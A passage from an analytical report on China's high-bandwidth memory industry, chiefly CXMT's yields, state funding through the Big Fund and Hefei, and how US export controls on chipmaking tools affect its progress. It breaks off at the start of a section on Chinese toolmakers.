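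The delay may have hurt CXMT less than it seems. If Washington had banned HBM overnight, Chinese designers would have needed CXMT's memory in 2025, when CXMT had hardly any to sell. CXMT mostly lost early practice with customers. Designers short of memory would have had reason to test its HBM2 and HBM3, despite their poor quality, and to report the faults. Instead, CXMT was still struggling to make eight-layer HBM3 reliably in mid-2026, and Wang and colleagues thought the company was increasingly likely to skip that generation and go straight to HBM3E.

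Smuggling has also weakened the ban. According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung's HBM loosely to very simple processors in late 2024 and early 2025, which made the product look legal to export and let Chinese buyers remove the memory. Those sales appear to have stopped, but Wang and colleagues report that HBM still reaches China through foreign offices, partner companies and packaging firms in third countries. Nvidia processors sold under licence also bring in HBM, although Beijing limits their purchase.

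Smuggled memory now affects CXMT's prices more than its sales volume. CXMT's customers are so short of memory that smugglers can't take much business from it, but CXMT can't charge more than smugglers do for an equivalent stack. If smuggling became easier, the $600 price in the example would fall, and CXMT would need a higher yield before it preferred HBM to commodity DRAM.

### Whether protected sales are bringing learning

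CXMT is improving, but protected sales can explain little of that so far. It began developing HBM3E as early as 2024 and has sent customers two versions, one with changes meant to raise yields. If Reuters' sources and Morgan Stanley are both right, the yield rose from 20–30% to about 40% around the time production started, before CXMT could have sold much. That progress came from development work and samples. The ban may have helped by making chip designers more willing to test the samples, but CXMT had not yet gone through the cycle of selling, producing and learning that the infant-industry argument describes.

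The first half of 2027 will be a better test. If CXMT sells what it makes and its yield reaches 50% or more, protected sales may have helped. If the yield stalls while customers keep buying, missing tools or weak competition will be more likely explanations than a lack of orders. CXMT faces some competition at home. 快科技 expects several kinds of Chinese HBM to appear, including memory that Huawei designs for its own processors. Huawei has not said who manufactures it. If CXMT does, Huawei's orders give CXMT more experience. If another company does, CXMT has lost some orders from its largest potential customer.

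More demand would make little difference to CXMT in the near term. Morgan Stanley estimates that China's output of HBM3E in 2027 will be enough for about 800,000 AI processors, and that more than 80% of the AI chips China ships that year will have to do without domestic HBM. That implies total shipments of more than four million chips. 장 reports that CXMT's new 17.1 billion yuan stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai has also been delayed from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year. A stricter ban would raise the price of CXMT's HBM, but it could hardly raise the number of stacks CXMT sells in 2027, because that depends on its wafers, yield and packaging capacity.

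## What the Big Fund and local governments pay for

Money could ease the shortages of wafers, working stacks and packaging capacity that limit CXMT's HBM sales. One argument is therefore that the US controls speed up Chinese HBM by prompting the Chinese government to spend more.

The Chinese state has spent heavily on memory, but most of CXMT's funding came from a programme that predates the controls, and the newest national fund mostly invests in other things. CXMT now earns so much from commodity DRAM that it hardly needs state support.

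### How the Big Fund works

The Big Fund consists of three state-led investment companies, called phases. Each raises money from its shareholders and buys stakes in chip companies, either directly or through sub-funds that specialise in one part of the industry. Unlike a grant, a stake can make money for the state. *集成电路大基金三期注册成立，算力与存储有望获得重点投入* (陈, 2024) lists China Mobile, the state tobacco monopoly and an arm of China Development Bank among the founding shareholders of Phase I. Phase III has 19 shareholders. The Ministry of Finance is the largest, with 17.4%, and five big state banks together hold 30.8%, according to TechNode.

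环球网's *官宣!国家大基金三期成立,AI相关芯片或成为新的投资重点* (2024) reports that Phase I of the Big Fund attracted more than 500 billion yuan from local and private funds, and Phase II nearly 600 billion, though some of that money would presumably have gone into chips anyway.

| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2014 | 2019 | May 2024 |
| Capital | 139 billion yuan | 204 billion yuan | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) |
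| Main emphasis | Chip factories | Chip factories, with more for equipment and materials | Packaging, equipment and materials, AI chips |
| Stake in YMTC | 11.97% | 11.38% | None disclosed |
| Stake in CXMT | None disclosed | 8.73% before CXMT's listing | None disclosed |

The amounts come from Lim's *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (2024). The stakes come from TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), which gives a rounder figure of 130 billion yuan for Phase I.

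Corruption has damaged the fund. In July 2022 China's corruption watchdog began investigating its general manager and several other executives. Prosecutors later brought bribery charges against the former head of the company that manages the fund's investments. Nobody has published an estimate of how much money the earlier phases lost to corruption, but the scandal seems to have slowed Phase III. According to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Chinese magazine Caixin, investors expected the new phase to be more cautious after the crackdown. In September 2025, sixteen months after Phase III was founded, a filing revealed its first investment.

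### Where the claim about memory came from

Within days of Phase III's founding, Chinese media reported that it would favour HBM. 环球网 cited the stockbroker Huaxin Securities, which thought the fund "more likely" to give priority to HBM and other expensive kinds of DRAM because AI was making memory more important. (Huaxin Securities is a different company from Huaxin Investment Management, which runs the Big Fund.) On 28 May, *China's Third Big Fund to Have Wider Investment Scope, Insiders Say* (Li and Fan, 2024) carried almost the same forecast in English and attributed it to an unnamed industry insider.

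The two reports probably share a source, because both wrongly describe the first two phases as concentrated on equipment and materials. Phase I mainly financed factories. Chen, an analyst at another broker, made a similar prediction on 29 May in a note that also suggested memory shares to buy. None of these reports cites a document or an official from the fund. Brokers reasoned that HBM would be a sensible investment for the fund, and within a week this was circulating as news about the fund's plans.

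A year later the expectation had changed. In June 2025 Bloomberg reported, as Tom's Hardware relayed, that Phase III would concentrate on lithography machines and chip design software. The deals disclosed since then fit neither forecast very well:

| Company | Business | Known terms | Connection to HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuojing Jianke | Equipment for bonding and stacking chips | 450 million yuan | Makes tools for HBM |
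| Anhui Juhe Microelectronics | Advanced packaging and substrates | 18% stake | Indirect |
| Nantong Crystal | Materials for lithography | 25% stake | Indirect |
| Tiansui Xinyuan | Image and display processing designs | 300 million yuan for 31.58% | None |
| YunSilicon, TsingMicro, Beijing Aijieko Xin | Networking and AI chips | Not disclosed | Possible customers at most |

Most of this list comes from TrendForce, which drew on the Chinese trade site ijiwei. The Nantong Crystal deal appears in TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Invested in Lithographic Material Related Company* (2025).

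Tuojing Jianke is the only company on the list whose products are meant for HBM. It is an offshoot of the toolmaker Piotech and was Phase III's first investment, according to Trivium China's *The Big Fund III to make first investment in toolmaker* (2025). One of its specialities is hybrid bonding, which joins the metal contacts of two dies directly instead of through tiny solder bumps. 毛 (2024), in *跨越带宽增长极限，HBM赋能AI新纪元*, expects HBM makers to adopt the method as the contacts move closer together. The investment may therefore help later generations of Chinese HBM more than the HBM3E that CXMT is trying to make now.

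毛 names CXMT, Wuhan Xinxin (XMC) and Huawei as China's HBM developers, and no disclosed deal gives Phase III a stake in any of them. Caixin's *Chipmaker YMTC Cedes Control of Foundry Unit Ahead of Mega IPO* (2026) reports that YMTC agreed in June to sell 39% of Wuhan Xinxin, and with it control, to an investment firm owned by the Wuhan authorities. YMTC is selling shares it already holds, so the payment goes to YMTC and gives Wuhan Xinxin nothing to spend on HBM. Cao (2026), in *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*, reports that the Big Fund reached that position the same month, but SMIC makes processors and other logic chips.

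The public record is far from complete. The two Phase III deals with known prices total 750 million yuan, less than half a percent of the 160 billion yuan the phase had when it began investing, according to Li in *China's Big Fund Phase 3*. A large memory investment could still follow. State money also reaches HBM outside the Big Fund. The Information described Huawei's HBM group as state-funded, though nobody has published the amount. But on the evidence so far, the claim that Phase III focuses on memory is wrong.

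### What Hefei paid for

The city of Hefei did more than the Big Fund to create CXMT. It provided 14.4 billion of the first 18 billion yuan. CXMT's parent company, 长鑫科技 (2025), told the Shanghai Stock Exchange in reply to its questions that a city-owned firm built the factory and provided loans or guarantees while CXMT's operating company worked on the technology. The city firm handed over the buildings as a capital contribution in November 2018.

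City officials also required CXMT to report its spending every week and get approval for any large financing. In November 2020 Hefei gave up control of CXMT, partly because the outside investors the company wanted to attract preferred one tied to its founder. Phase II of the Big Fund joined a month later, and it now nominates two of CXMT's eleven directors.

Hefei kept paying after that, sometimes for individual factories. In August 2022 a city investment company made a one-year loan to Changxin Xinqiao, a CXMT factory company in which it then held 49%. CXMT has since built much of its capacity through factory companies of this kind. Wang and colleagues found in CXMT's filings that it is entitled to only about 31% of the profits of Changxin Xinqiao and of its Beijing counterpart, but controls more than 70% of the votes in each because other investors have agreed to vote with it. So outside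 investors, some of them state-owned, pay most of the cost of a factory and let CXMT run it.

CXMT lost 16.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 7.1 billion in 2024 (王, 2026, *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储*), and its accumulated deficit was still 36.65 billion yuan at the end of 2025. These losses would have driven away most private investors, but Hefei's investment companies did not sell. In June 2024, the investment arms of five state banks put in another 3.9 billion yuan. The same five banks own 30.8% of the Big Fund's Phase III.

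Hefei's support for CXMT had limits. In May 2023 its nominee on the board voted against more borrowing by the Beijing factory company because it would add to CXMT's debts, while the founder's nominee voted in favour. But CXMT also made stacked memory a priority that year, and it could not have done so without investors willing to cover its losses.

Judging local investment by CXMT alone would overrate it, because other cities have done much worse. The Wuhan government backed Wuhan Hongxin, which began building in 2018, hired one of Taiwan's best-known chip engineers and closed in June 2021 without selling a chip. Lim attributes the collapse to malpractice and fraud that left the company with a huge funding shortfall.

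### CXMT's listing and its profits

CXMT went public in Shanghai on 27 July 2026. It had planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan of the proceeds: 13 billion on upgrading its DRAM technology, 9 billion on longer-term research and 7.5 billion on improving its production lines. It raised almost twice as much, 57.92 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), and The Standard reported that the total could reach 66.61 billion if the banks took up an option on extra shares. None of the planned projects is for HBM. The products that CXMT's prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (长鑫科技, 2025), names in explaining why the company wants to list are DDR5 and LPDDR5, the equivalent for phones.

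CXMT raised all this money without promising investors any HBM, but this does not show that it is neglecting HBM, since better DRAM production lines also make better dies for HBM. CXMT also has a reason to say little about HBM in public. Wang and colleagues suspect that it arranged its share ownership partly to look less state-controlled to the people who write US export rules, and leaving HBM out of a prospectus could serve the same purpose. The stock exchange also helped CXMT keep information secret by putting it through a new confidential review, which 王's newspaper describes as a way to protect sensitive technology. CXMT was the first company to get through it.

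CXMT's profits have since exceeded the amount it raised in its share sale. From January to September 2026 it made a net profit of 132.0 billion yuan on revenue of 269.0 billion, including a profit of 54.4 billion in the third quarter, according to 每日经济新闻's *长鑫科技：2026年前三季度净利润1320.4亿元 同比扭亏为盈* (2026). Its gross margin that quarter was 89.53%, according to 陳 (2026), in *長鑫存儲季度利潤540億 上市後首份業績亮眼*. In a briefing covered by Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, CXMT's chief executive attributed the growth to more capacity and to the DRAM shortage that began in 2025. The shortage is worldwide, so the export controls explain little of the growth.

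CXMT's profit over nine months is nine times Hefei's original 14.4 billion yuan and nearly matches the whole of Phase I, but it may not yet exceed the total that all investors have put into the company and its factories. At the end of 2025 the group's assets exceeded its debts by about 140 billion yuan, despite an accumulated deficit of 36.65 billion, which suggests that investors had contributed about 180 billion. One more quarter like the last would take CXMT's 2026 profit past that total.

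The state has also gained on paper. New shares diluted Phase II's stake in CXMT to about 7.9%. CXMT's shares closed their first day of trading at 49 yuan (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO*, 2026), which made that stake worth roughly 260 billion yuan, more than the 204 billion Phase II started with. The fund could not have sold at that price, because only 6.73% of CXMT's shares were free to trade and a large sale would have pushed the price down. But even a fraction of that value would pay for a lot of new investment.

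### Whether the controls brought the money

The Big Fund began in 2014 and Hefei began supporting CXMT in 2016, both before the October 2022 limits on DRAM tools. The fund's phases have started five years apart, so a third was due in 2024 with or without new controls. Phase III came about six months before the HBM ban, so it cannot have been a response to the ban itself, although Beijing may have seen one coming.

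The controls may have made Phase III larger. Phase II was 47% bigger than Phase I. If Phase III had grown by the same proportion, it would have had about 300 billion yuan instead of 344 billion. This comparison is crude because it relies on only two earlier phases. It could also understate the effect, since US restrictions were already tightening when China set up Phase II. The AI boom could equally explain the extra 44 billion.

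The evidence that the controls changed what the fund buys is better. KrASIA's *China targets lithography, EDA in new chip fund* (2025) describes the planned move into lithography and design software as a response to tighter US export rules, and the disclosed deals include equipment and materials that Chinese companies struggle to buy abroad. Memory makers have benefited directly at least once, when the Big Fund committed 12.9 billion yuan to YMTC soon after the US put it on the Entity List. For HBM, though, the clearest result so far is 450 million yuan for Tuojing Jianke, which is less than CXMT earned in an average day last quarter.

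### Whether money is what Chinese HBM lacks

CXMT's profit in the third quarter averaged about 590 million yuan a day. Five weeks of that profit would cover all its research and development from 2023 to 2025, which cost 20.6 billion yuan, and 29 days would cover its 17.1 billion yuan stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai. Even so, the plant is running about half a year late. On the day it published these results, CXMT announced that it would spend 1 to 2 billion yuan buying back its shares. That is a small sum for CXMT, but a company short of money for HBM would be unlikely to spend even that much on a buyback.

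Wang and colleagues think CXMT's main problems are the low share of good HBM dies on each wafer and the damage to dies during stacking. They suspect that die yields are poor because CXMT lacks equipment and manufacturing experience. Money can buy some experience. CXMT has recruited heavily in South Korea and Taiwan, and Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it. Money can also pay for more test wafers and cover losses on early production. But CXMT cannot buy a machine that no supplier may sell to China, and developing a Chinese replacement takes time as well as money.

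Rising DRAM prices have also made it more expensive for CXMT to divert wafers to HBM. Wang and colleagues' forecasts imply that CXMT was processing roughly 320,000 wafers a month in the third quarter. If so, the 30,000 a month that they expect it to assign to HBM would bring in about 45 billion yuan a year as commodity DRAM, twice as much as at first-quarter prices. CXMT could afford to give up that revenue, but its shareholders would need a good reason to accept the loss.

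The largest of those shareholders are state bodies, so in 2026 the state can do more for Chinese HBM by influencing how CXMT uses its wafers than by giving it more money. If the controls have made officials more determined to have Chinese HBM, the effect would be on how CXMT uses its wafers, which would not appear in any list of Big Fund deals.

State money could still make a difference to smaller suppliers, which have no DRAM profits to fund their work. Tuojing Jianke set out to raise about 1 billion yuan in 2025, and Phase III of the Big Fund provided nearly half. If the company's bonding machines work well enough for CXMT to use, that investment could speed up a later generation of Chinese HBM more than a far larger payment to CXMT would.

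## How restrictions on tools delay Chinese HBM

CXMT can afford to build HBM factories, but it cannot buy all the machines it wants for them. The US bars some tools from China altogether and others only from factories that make advanced chips, as CSIS explains. The restrictions most hinder CXMT's printing of DRAM dies, and they will probably hinder it more after HBM4. For now, CXMT may lose as many stacks to inexperience as to missing tools, and inexperience would slow the company under any export policy.

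### Printing DRAM dies without EUV

Chipmakers print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Most of their printing machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The newest, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose shorter wavelength allows finer lines. China can't buy EUV machines.

DRAM makers call their recent manufacturing processes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ (Korean companies write the last three as 1a, 1b and 1c), from oldest to newest, and each has smaller memory cells than the one before. In 2025 CXMT was making 1z while its three rivals were shipping 1γ, according to Zakaria, who thinks 1z dies are good enough for HBM3 but not for later generations. Even 1z took CXMT past the 18-nanometre limit that Washington had set in 2022. Electronics360's *Chinese memory vendors catching up quickly* (2025) reports that CXMT was selling DDR5 made with a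 16-nanometre process.

A factory can use self-aligned quadruple patterning to make finer lines than DUV can print directly. It prints a set of lines with DUV, coats their sides with a thin film and strips away the originals, which leaves two lines for every one printed. Repeating the coating and stripping gives four, so the factory can make lines 32 nanometres apart by printing lines 128 nanometres apart. The method suits long parallel lines, but contacts are harder to make. These tiny plugs join each transistor to its capacitor and its wiring, and each has to land on the right spot without touching the wire buried beside it.

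Micron made its 1α process without EUV in 2021, did the same with 1β, and uses EUV for only one layer of 1γ. Zakaria therefore expects CXMT to reach 1β with DUV, which would be enough for HBM4. At 1γ, which Zakaria associates with HBM4E, CXMT would fail or have very low yields.

The workaround also uses up factory capacity. Zakaria cites estimates that EUV removes 20% to 30% of the steps in an advanced process and improves yield by 3% to 5%. A factory without EUV therefore needs roughly 25% to 43% more steps for each wafer. Many of the extra steps need etching or thin-film deposition machines, and Washington restricts some of those machines too.

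Micron made 1β DRAM without EUV, but it could buy the best DUV, etching and measuring machines and call in the suppliers' engineers when a machine failed. Wang and colleagues also think CXMT can reach its equivalent of 1α with DUV, but they expect lower yields and a more difficult start to production.

### Etching and metal gates

Each DRAM cell stores its charge in a capacitor inside a deep, narrow hole. The holes were about 40 times as deep as they were wide in the 1x process, and the ratio is closer to 60 in the newest processes. The US restricts the machines that etch these holes and those that etch through-silicon vias.

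Zakaria doesn't expect either restriction to stop CXMT, because the Chinese companies AMEC and Naura sell substitutes. This argument is strong for the vias, since HBM needs vias three to five micrometres wide and AMEC advertises a machine that can make them as narrow as one micrometre. It is weaker for the capacitors. AMEC markets its capacitor machine for the 1x process and beyond, which is little evidence that it can handle 1β. By Zakaria's figures, Chinese suppliers also meet only about 15% of the country's need for advanced etching and 5% to 10% of its need for deposition. CXMT can do without foreign etching machines only if the Chinese ones work in mass production and their makers can build enough of them.

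CXMT has also struggled with high-κ metal gates, which make the transistors around the memory cells faster and help them leak less current. Processor makers have used these gates for years, but their methods involve more heat than DRAM cells can withstand, so CXMT has to find a sequence of steps that works for both the transistors and the cells. Zakaria regards this as a problem of trial and error, since Chinese companies can make most of the equipment.

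### The base die

The base die limits the stack's bandwidth, however good the DRAM dies are. The best base dies for HBM4 come from logic processes of 5 nanometres or below. SMIC, China's main manufacturer of logic chips, struggles to make chips below 7 nanometres without very low yields, again because it lacks EUV. CXMT could legally ask the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its base dies, but the experts Zakaria consulted thought TSMC might refuse for political reasons.

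CXMT could instead use a 12-nanometre logic process, as its rivals do for their cheaper versions, or follow Micron and make the base die with a 1β memory process. Zakaria estimates that Micron's approach reduces bandwidth by about 10%, but the loss may be smaller. Micron advertises 2.8 terabytes a second for HBM4, or about 11 gigabits a second on each line, while Zakaria puts Micron at 9 and its Korean rivals at 10 or more. Zakaria suspects that Micron's claims of 11 are misleading, but if they are right, CXMT could make a respectable HBM4 without advanced logic. Micron has turned to TSMC for HBM4E, and CXMT's trouble with base dies will probably begin with that generation.

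### Stacking and bonding

The December 2024 rules cover some packaging equipment, but not the machines that bond the dies of a stack together. CXMT's problems with bonding have more to do with skill and materials than with equipment. It is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method of heating the whole stack at once, which tends to warp thin dies, a problem SK Hynix took years to control. SK Hynix also has an exclusive deal with the Japanese company Namics for its moulding compound, which would hold CXMT back even without export controls. CXMT has to develop a compound with another supplier, and Zakaria expects that to take years.

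### How Zakaria's forecast has held up

In late 2025, Zakaria expected CXMT to make HBM3 in 2026 and cited estimates that its yield would stay below 40% until the second half of 2026. CXMT has since started making HBM3E, one generation beyond what Zakaria thought its 1z process could support. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) reports that CXMT is using DUV to make HBM3E and that quantities are still limited.

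Zakaria's forecast was partly right. CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3 in tests, as expected if the dies came from a 1z process, and the yield estimate was about right. Zakaria's central claim, that the serious obstacles come after HBM4, is still untested because CXMT has not made HBM4. But CXMT had more trouble with the earlier generations than Zakaria's account implied. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues found that it was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably and was having even more difficulty with twelve layers.

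### Missing tools or missing experience

Wang and colleagues model CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 as having an overall yield of about 25%, the product of a front-end yield of 35% (working dies on a wafer) and a back-end yield of 70% (stacks that survive assembly). CXMT has to test the dies before stacking them, because if it stacked untested dies, the chance that all eight were good would be 0.35 to the eighth power, or about one in 4,400.

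Of every 1,000 dies, CXMT loses 650 on the wafer and another 105 in stacking. The table compares two possible improvements.

| | CXMT as modelled | Perfect stacking | Better dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end yield | 35% | 35% | 70% |
| Back-end yield | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Dies in working stacks, per 1,000 made | 245 | 350 | 490 |

Doubling CXMT's front-end yield to 70% would help far more than perfect stacking. That benchmark is reasonable because SK Hynix's overall HBM3E yield is around 70%, so its front-end yield must be at least that high. Wang and colleagues still call stacking the major obstacle, probably because they are looking ahead to taller stacks. If 70% of eight-layer stacks work, each layer succeeds about 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only about 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

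Most of the stacking losses come from inexperience. CXMT and its packaging partners can buy bonding machines. The faults that Wang and colleagues list, such as cracked dies, warping and heat stress, also occur in the leading companies' twelve-layer HBM4.

The losses on the wafer are harder to explain. A lack of EUV machines can't be the main reason, since Micron made 1z without them and EUV would add only a few percentage points of yield. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies, so each is more likely to contain a defect, and they must meet stricter standards. But Wang and colleagues suspect that CXMT's yield on this process is below the usual 85% to 90% even for ordinary DRAM, and they blame limited equipment and know-how.

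Nobody outside CXMT can measure how much each contributes. If tools and servicing account for half of the gap between 35% and 70%, full access to foreign equipment would raise CXMT's front-end yield to 52.5% and its overall yield to about 37%. CXMT would get 50% more stacks from the same wafers but would still be far behind SK Hynix.

CXMT's HBM3E yield reportedly rose in late 2026 with no relaxation of the controls. If the rise is real, it suggests that inexperience has a large effect on yield, since the improvement would have to come from better designs, better use of existing machines or Chinese replacement machines. However, EconoTimes still reported a yield of 20% to 30% on 7 December.

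### The engineers who left in 2025

Chipmaking machines need constant adjustment, so suppliers often station their own engineers in a customer's factory. CXMT lost many of these engineers in early 2025. On 15 January the Bureau of Industry and Security widened its definition of advanced DRAM, and in mid-February American equipment companies began withdrawing their staff from CXMT's factories, according to TrendForce's *CXMT's Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025).

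The new definition had such an effect because it covered everything CXMT made, so the company could no longer keep American support by making simpler chips. The area of a standard memory cell is six times the square of the half-pitch. At 18 nanometres that is 0.00194 square micrometres, the limit the Bureau had set in December. The January limit of 0.0026 corresponds to nearly 21 nanometres. TrendForce found that it covered CXMT's older G3 process, already in mass production, as well as the newer G4.

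TrendForce expected American suppliers' withdrawal from CXMT to reduce its yields, wafer starts and output in 2025 and 2026. The South China Morning Post reported a similar withdrawal from YMTC in October 2022, so CXMT had more than two years' warning that it might need to service its own machines. In *US sanctions stall CXMT's DRAM expansion*, Fan also described the tighter restrictions as a threat to CXMT's growth.

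CXMT kept expanding, and Wang and colleagues estimated that its monthly wafer starts were on course to grow by about a third in 2026. TrendForce may still have been right that CXMT would produce less than it otherwise would have. Wang and colleagues also put CXMT's cost per bit of DDR5 more than 30% above its rivals'. An older process with larger cells would explain part of the gap, and lower yields could explain more.

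HBM shows clearer signs of delay. In April 2025, Wang expected CXMT to begin mass-producing HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but CXMT missed that date. The metal gates, the warping and the loss of the engineers may each have contributed. CXMT then started limited production of HBM3E slightly ahead of its 2027 target, so any setback in 2025 did not delay every later step by the same amount.

### How long the stockpiled tools will last

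Wang estimated in 2025 that CXMT had stockpiled enough equipment to sustain its DRAM and HBM production through 2026 or 2027. AI Frontiers repeats the estimate and attributes it to "one analysis", probably Wang's, so it should not count as a separate estimate.

A lithography machine can work for decades with spare parts and maintenance, so CXMT will not use up its machines the way Huawei uses up stored memory. CXMT will first run out of unused machines for new production lines, and later of parts for old ones. If Wang is right, CXMT's factories will keep running after 2027, but adding capacity or moving to a finer process will be harder.

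There is little sign of a shortage so far. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to keep expanding at a similar pace through 2028, which would be impossible if the stockpile ran out in 2027 and nothing replaced it. They presumably expect CXMT to keep buying foreign machines, use more Chinese ones, or both. China as a whole also has a large reserve. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) relays a count of 343 immersion machines, the most precise kind of DUV equipment. CXMT has to share these with SMIC, YMTC and others.

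Some of the delay in getting tools comes from a worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment, which *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) reports alongside pressure from US sanctions. CXMT would have to wait for some machines even if it could buy them freely.

### What CXMT can still buy

The United States can restrict foreign-made tools that contain chips made with American technology, as nearly all do. But it exempts companies from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar rules. According to Rhodium Group, Washington intended the exemption to encourage allies to adopt equivalent controls, since doing so would let them keep it.

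The Netherlands and Japan have not fully matched US restrictions. AI Frontiers reports that Dutch and Japanese companies may still sell China older immersion DUV machines, which CXMT can use for multiple patterning. The US also kept CXMT off the Entity List after Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that gets 45% of its revenue from China. McGuire (2025), testifying to a committee of the US House of Representatives, called the exemptions for allies one of the most significant gaps in the controls and proposed suspending them until the allies match US restrictions.

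The controls also don't cover machines for hybrid bonding, a method that makes stacks thinner. AI Frontiers expects this method to be critical for future generations of HBM, so China can buy the machines before it needs them.

The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would close some of these gaps. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls with those of the US, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).

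A servicing ban could hurt CXMT more than a sales ban, because even if CXMT stockpiled lenses and spare parts, it would still need engineers who know how to install them. The ban's success depends on the allies, who have objected to it. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner also opposed it, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Congress may not act on the bill before 2027. The long debate gives CXMT time to buy more machines and parts, as the expected HBM ban did in 2024.

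### Designs that need fewer restricted tools

CXMT's simplest alternative to copying its rivals' products exactly is a custom stack. Standard HBM has a fixed number of data lines so that any company's memory fits any company's processor. Huawei designs its own processors, so it could agree on a different number with CXMT, and Wang and colleagues expect custom HBM to let the two companies close the bandwidth gap. An HBM3 line carries 6.4 gigabits a second, so a stack with about 2,500 such lines would match the 2 terabytes a second of standard HBM4, which has 2,048 faster lines. The extra lines would take up space on every die and complicate the wiring to the processor, and they would not improve CXMT's yield.

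CXMT is also trying to shrink its memory cells without finer lithography. Today's cells cover an area of 6F², where F is the width of the narrowest line the process can draw. CXMT's new design stands the transistor upright and reduces the area by a third, to 4F². Nam (2026), in *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance*, asks how much this can achieve while CXMT's F is still as large as about 16 nanometres. A 4F² cell at 16 nanometres is the same size as a 6F² cell at about 13, which Wang associates with the 1β process. In theory, CXMT could move from 1z to the density of 1β with the lithography it already has.

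In late October CXMT said it had verified a 4F² prototype on wafers and would send samples of server memory to customers by the end of the year (권, 2026, *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수*). It has disclosed no yield and no date for mass production. Samsung showed a working 4F² test chip in February, so the design can work, but Micron doubts it will save much money (DIGITIMES, 2026, *Micron dismisses 4F-squared DRAM as CXMT presses ahead*). Micron also thinks the capacitors can't shrink enough to fit the smaller space, which CXMT disputes. SK Hynix, which can buy EUV machines, plans to use them to extend its existing 6F² design (Sherri Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix bets on EUV to extend 6F-squared DRAM*).

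The different choices suggest that the controls are pushing CXMT towards a riskier technology earlier than its rivals think worthwhile. If the technology works, CXMT could gain a lead in one part of DRAM. But its first product using the technology is for servers, and CXMT would still have to adapt the design to HBM dies, which are larger and harder to make.

A more radical alternative is to do without HBM. Sohail (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*, relays a Korean report that CXMT is turning to custom 3D DRAM and to 3D integrated circuits, which stack chips instead of placing them side by side. Chinese companies have made several sample chips and have projects with customers. Samsung and SK Hynix are cautious about these designs, partly because they earn so much from standard memory. Nobody has shown that the designs can match HBM in running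 AI models, or what they would cost and yield in mass production. Zakaria lists other possibilities, including stacked flash memory and chips that compute inside the memory, and considers all of them far from adoption. These alternatives are unlikely to relieve China's HBM shortage in 2027.

### One-time delays and lasting ones

CXMT had to train or hire replacements for the American engineers it lost, but it won't have to do so again for every new product. The lack of EUV is a recurring problem, because each new DRAM process has smaller features than the last and needs more elaborate workarounds.

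If a one-time setback delays CXMT by a year, the company stays a year further behind its rivals unless it then develops new generations faster than they do. In the table below, the leaders introduce a new generation every two years, and China starts making HBM3E in volume in 2027, three years after them. The dates after 2026 are assumptions.

| Generation | Leaders | China at the leaders' pace | China taking 18 months per generation | China taking 30 months per generation |
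|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 2024 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2029 | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| HBM4E | 2028 | 2031 | 2030 | 2032 |
| Next generation | 2030 | 2033 | mid-2031 | mid-2034 |
| Final gap | | 3 years | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |

If China improves only at the leaders' pace, it will make steady progress but stay the same number of years behind. The bandwidth of a leading stack rose from about 0.8 terabytes a second in 2022 to between 2 and 2.8 in 2026. If that growth continues, a company three years behind will always sell stacks with only 40% to 50% of the leaders' bandwidth.

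How far CXMT lags behind SK Hynix and Samsung depends on the measure. CXMT began limited production of HBM3E two to three years after they did, but its HBM3E performs like a product that SK Hynix was mass-producing in 2022. The controls caused only part of the gap by either measure, because CXMT entered HBM years late for commercial reasons.

The gap is most likely to grow at HBM4E, when the lack of EUV and advanced base dies would both begin to hurt Chinese production. A ban on servicing ASML's machines could cause problems sooner by making even DUV production less reliable. The gap could shrink if 4F² memory works, or if the leaders slow down. Wang and colleagues report that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra processor will use twelve-layer HBM4E instead of sixteen-layer, partly because the taller stacks are hard to make and waste too many wafers. If the leaders stay at twelve layers for longer, CXMT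 will have more time to learn to make twelve-layer stacks, and it can already buy the bonding machines it needs to make them.

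## Whether tool restrictions build up China's own toolmakers

The US restrictions are probably helping Chinese toolmakers, which could eventually supply some of the machines that CXMT cannot buy abroad. Their sales have grown quickly, especially in etching and thin-film deposition, but they have made little progress in lithography, where CXMT's problems will be worst. Even good Chinese substitutes would mostly undo a delay that the restrictions caused.

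### Why a factory would buy an unproven machine

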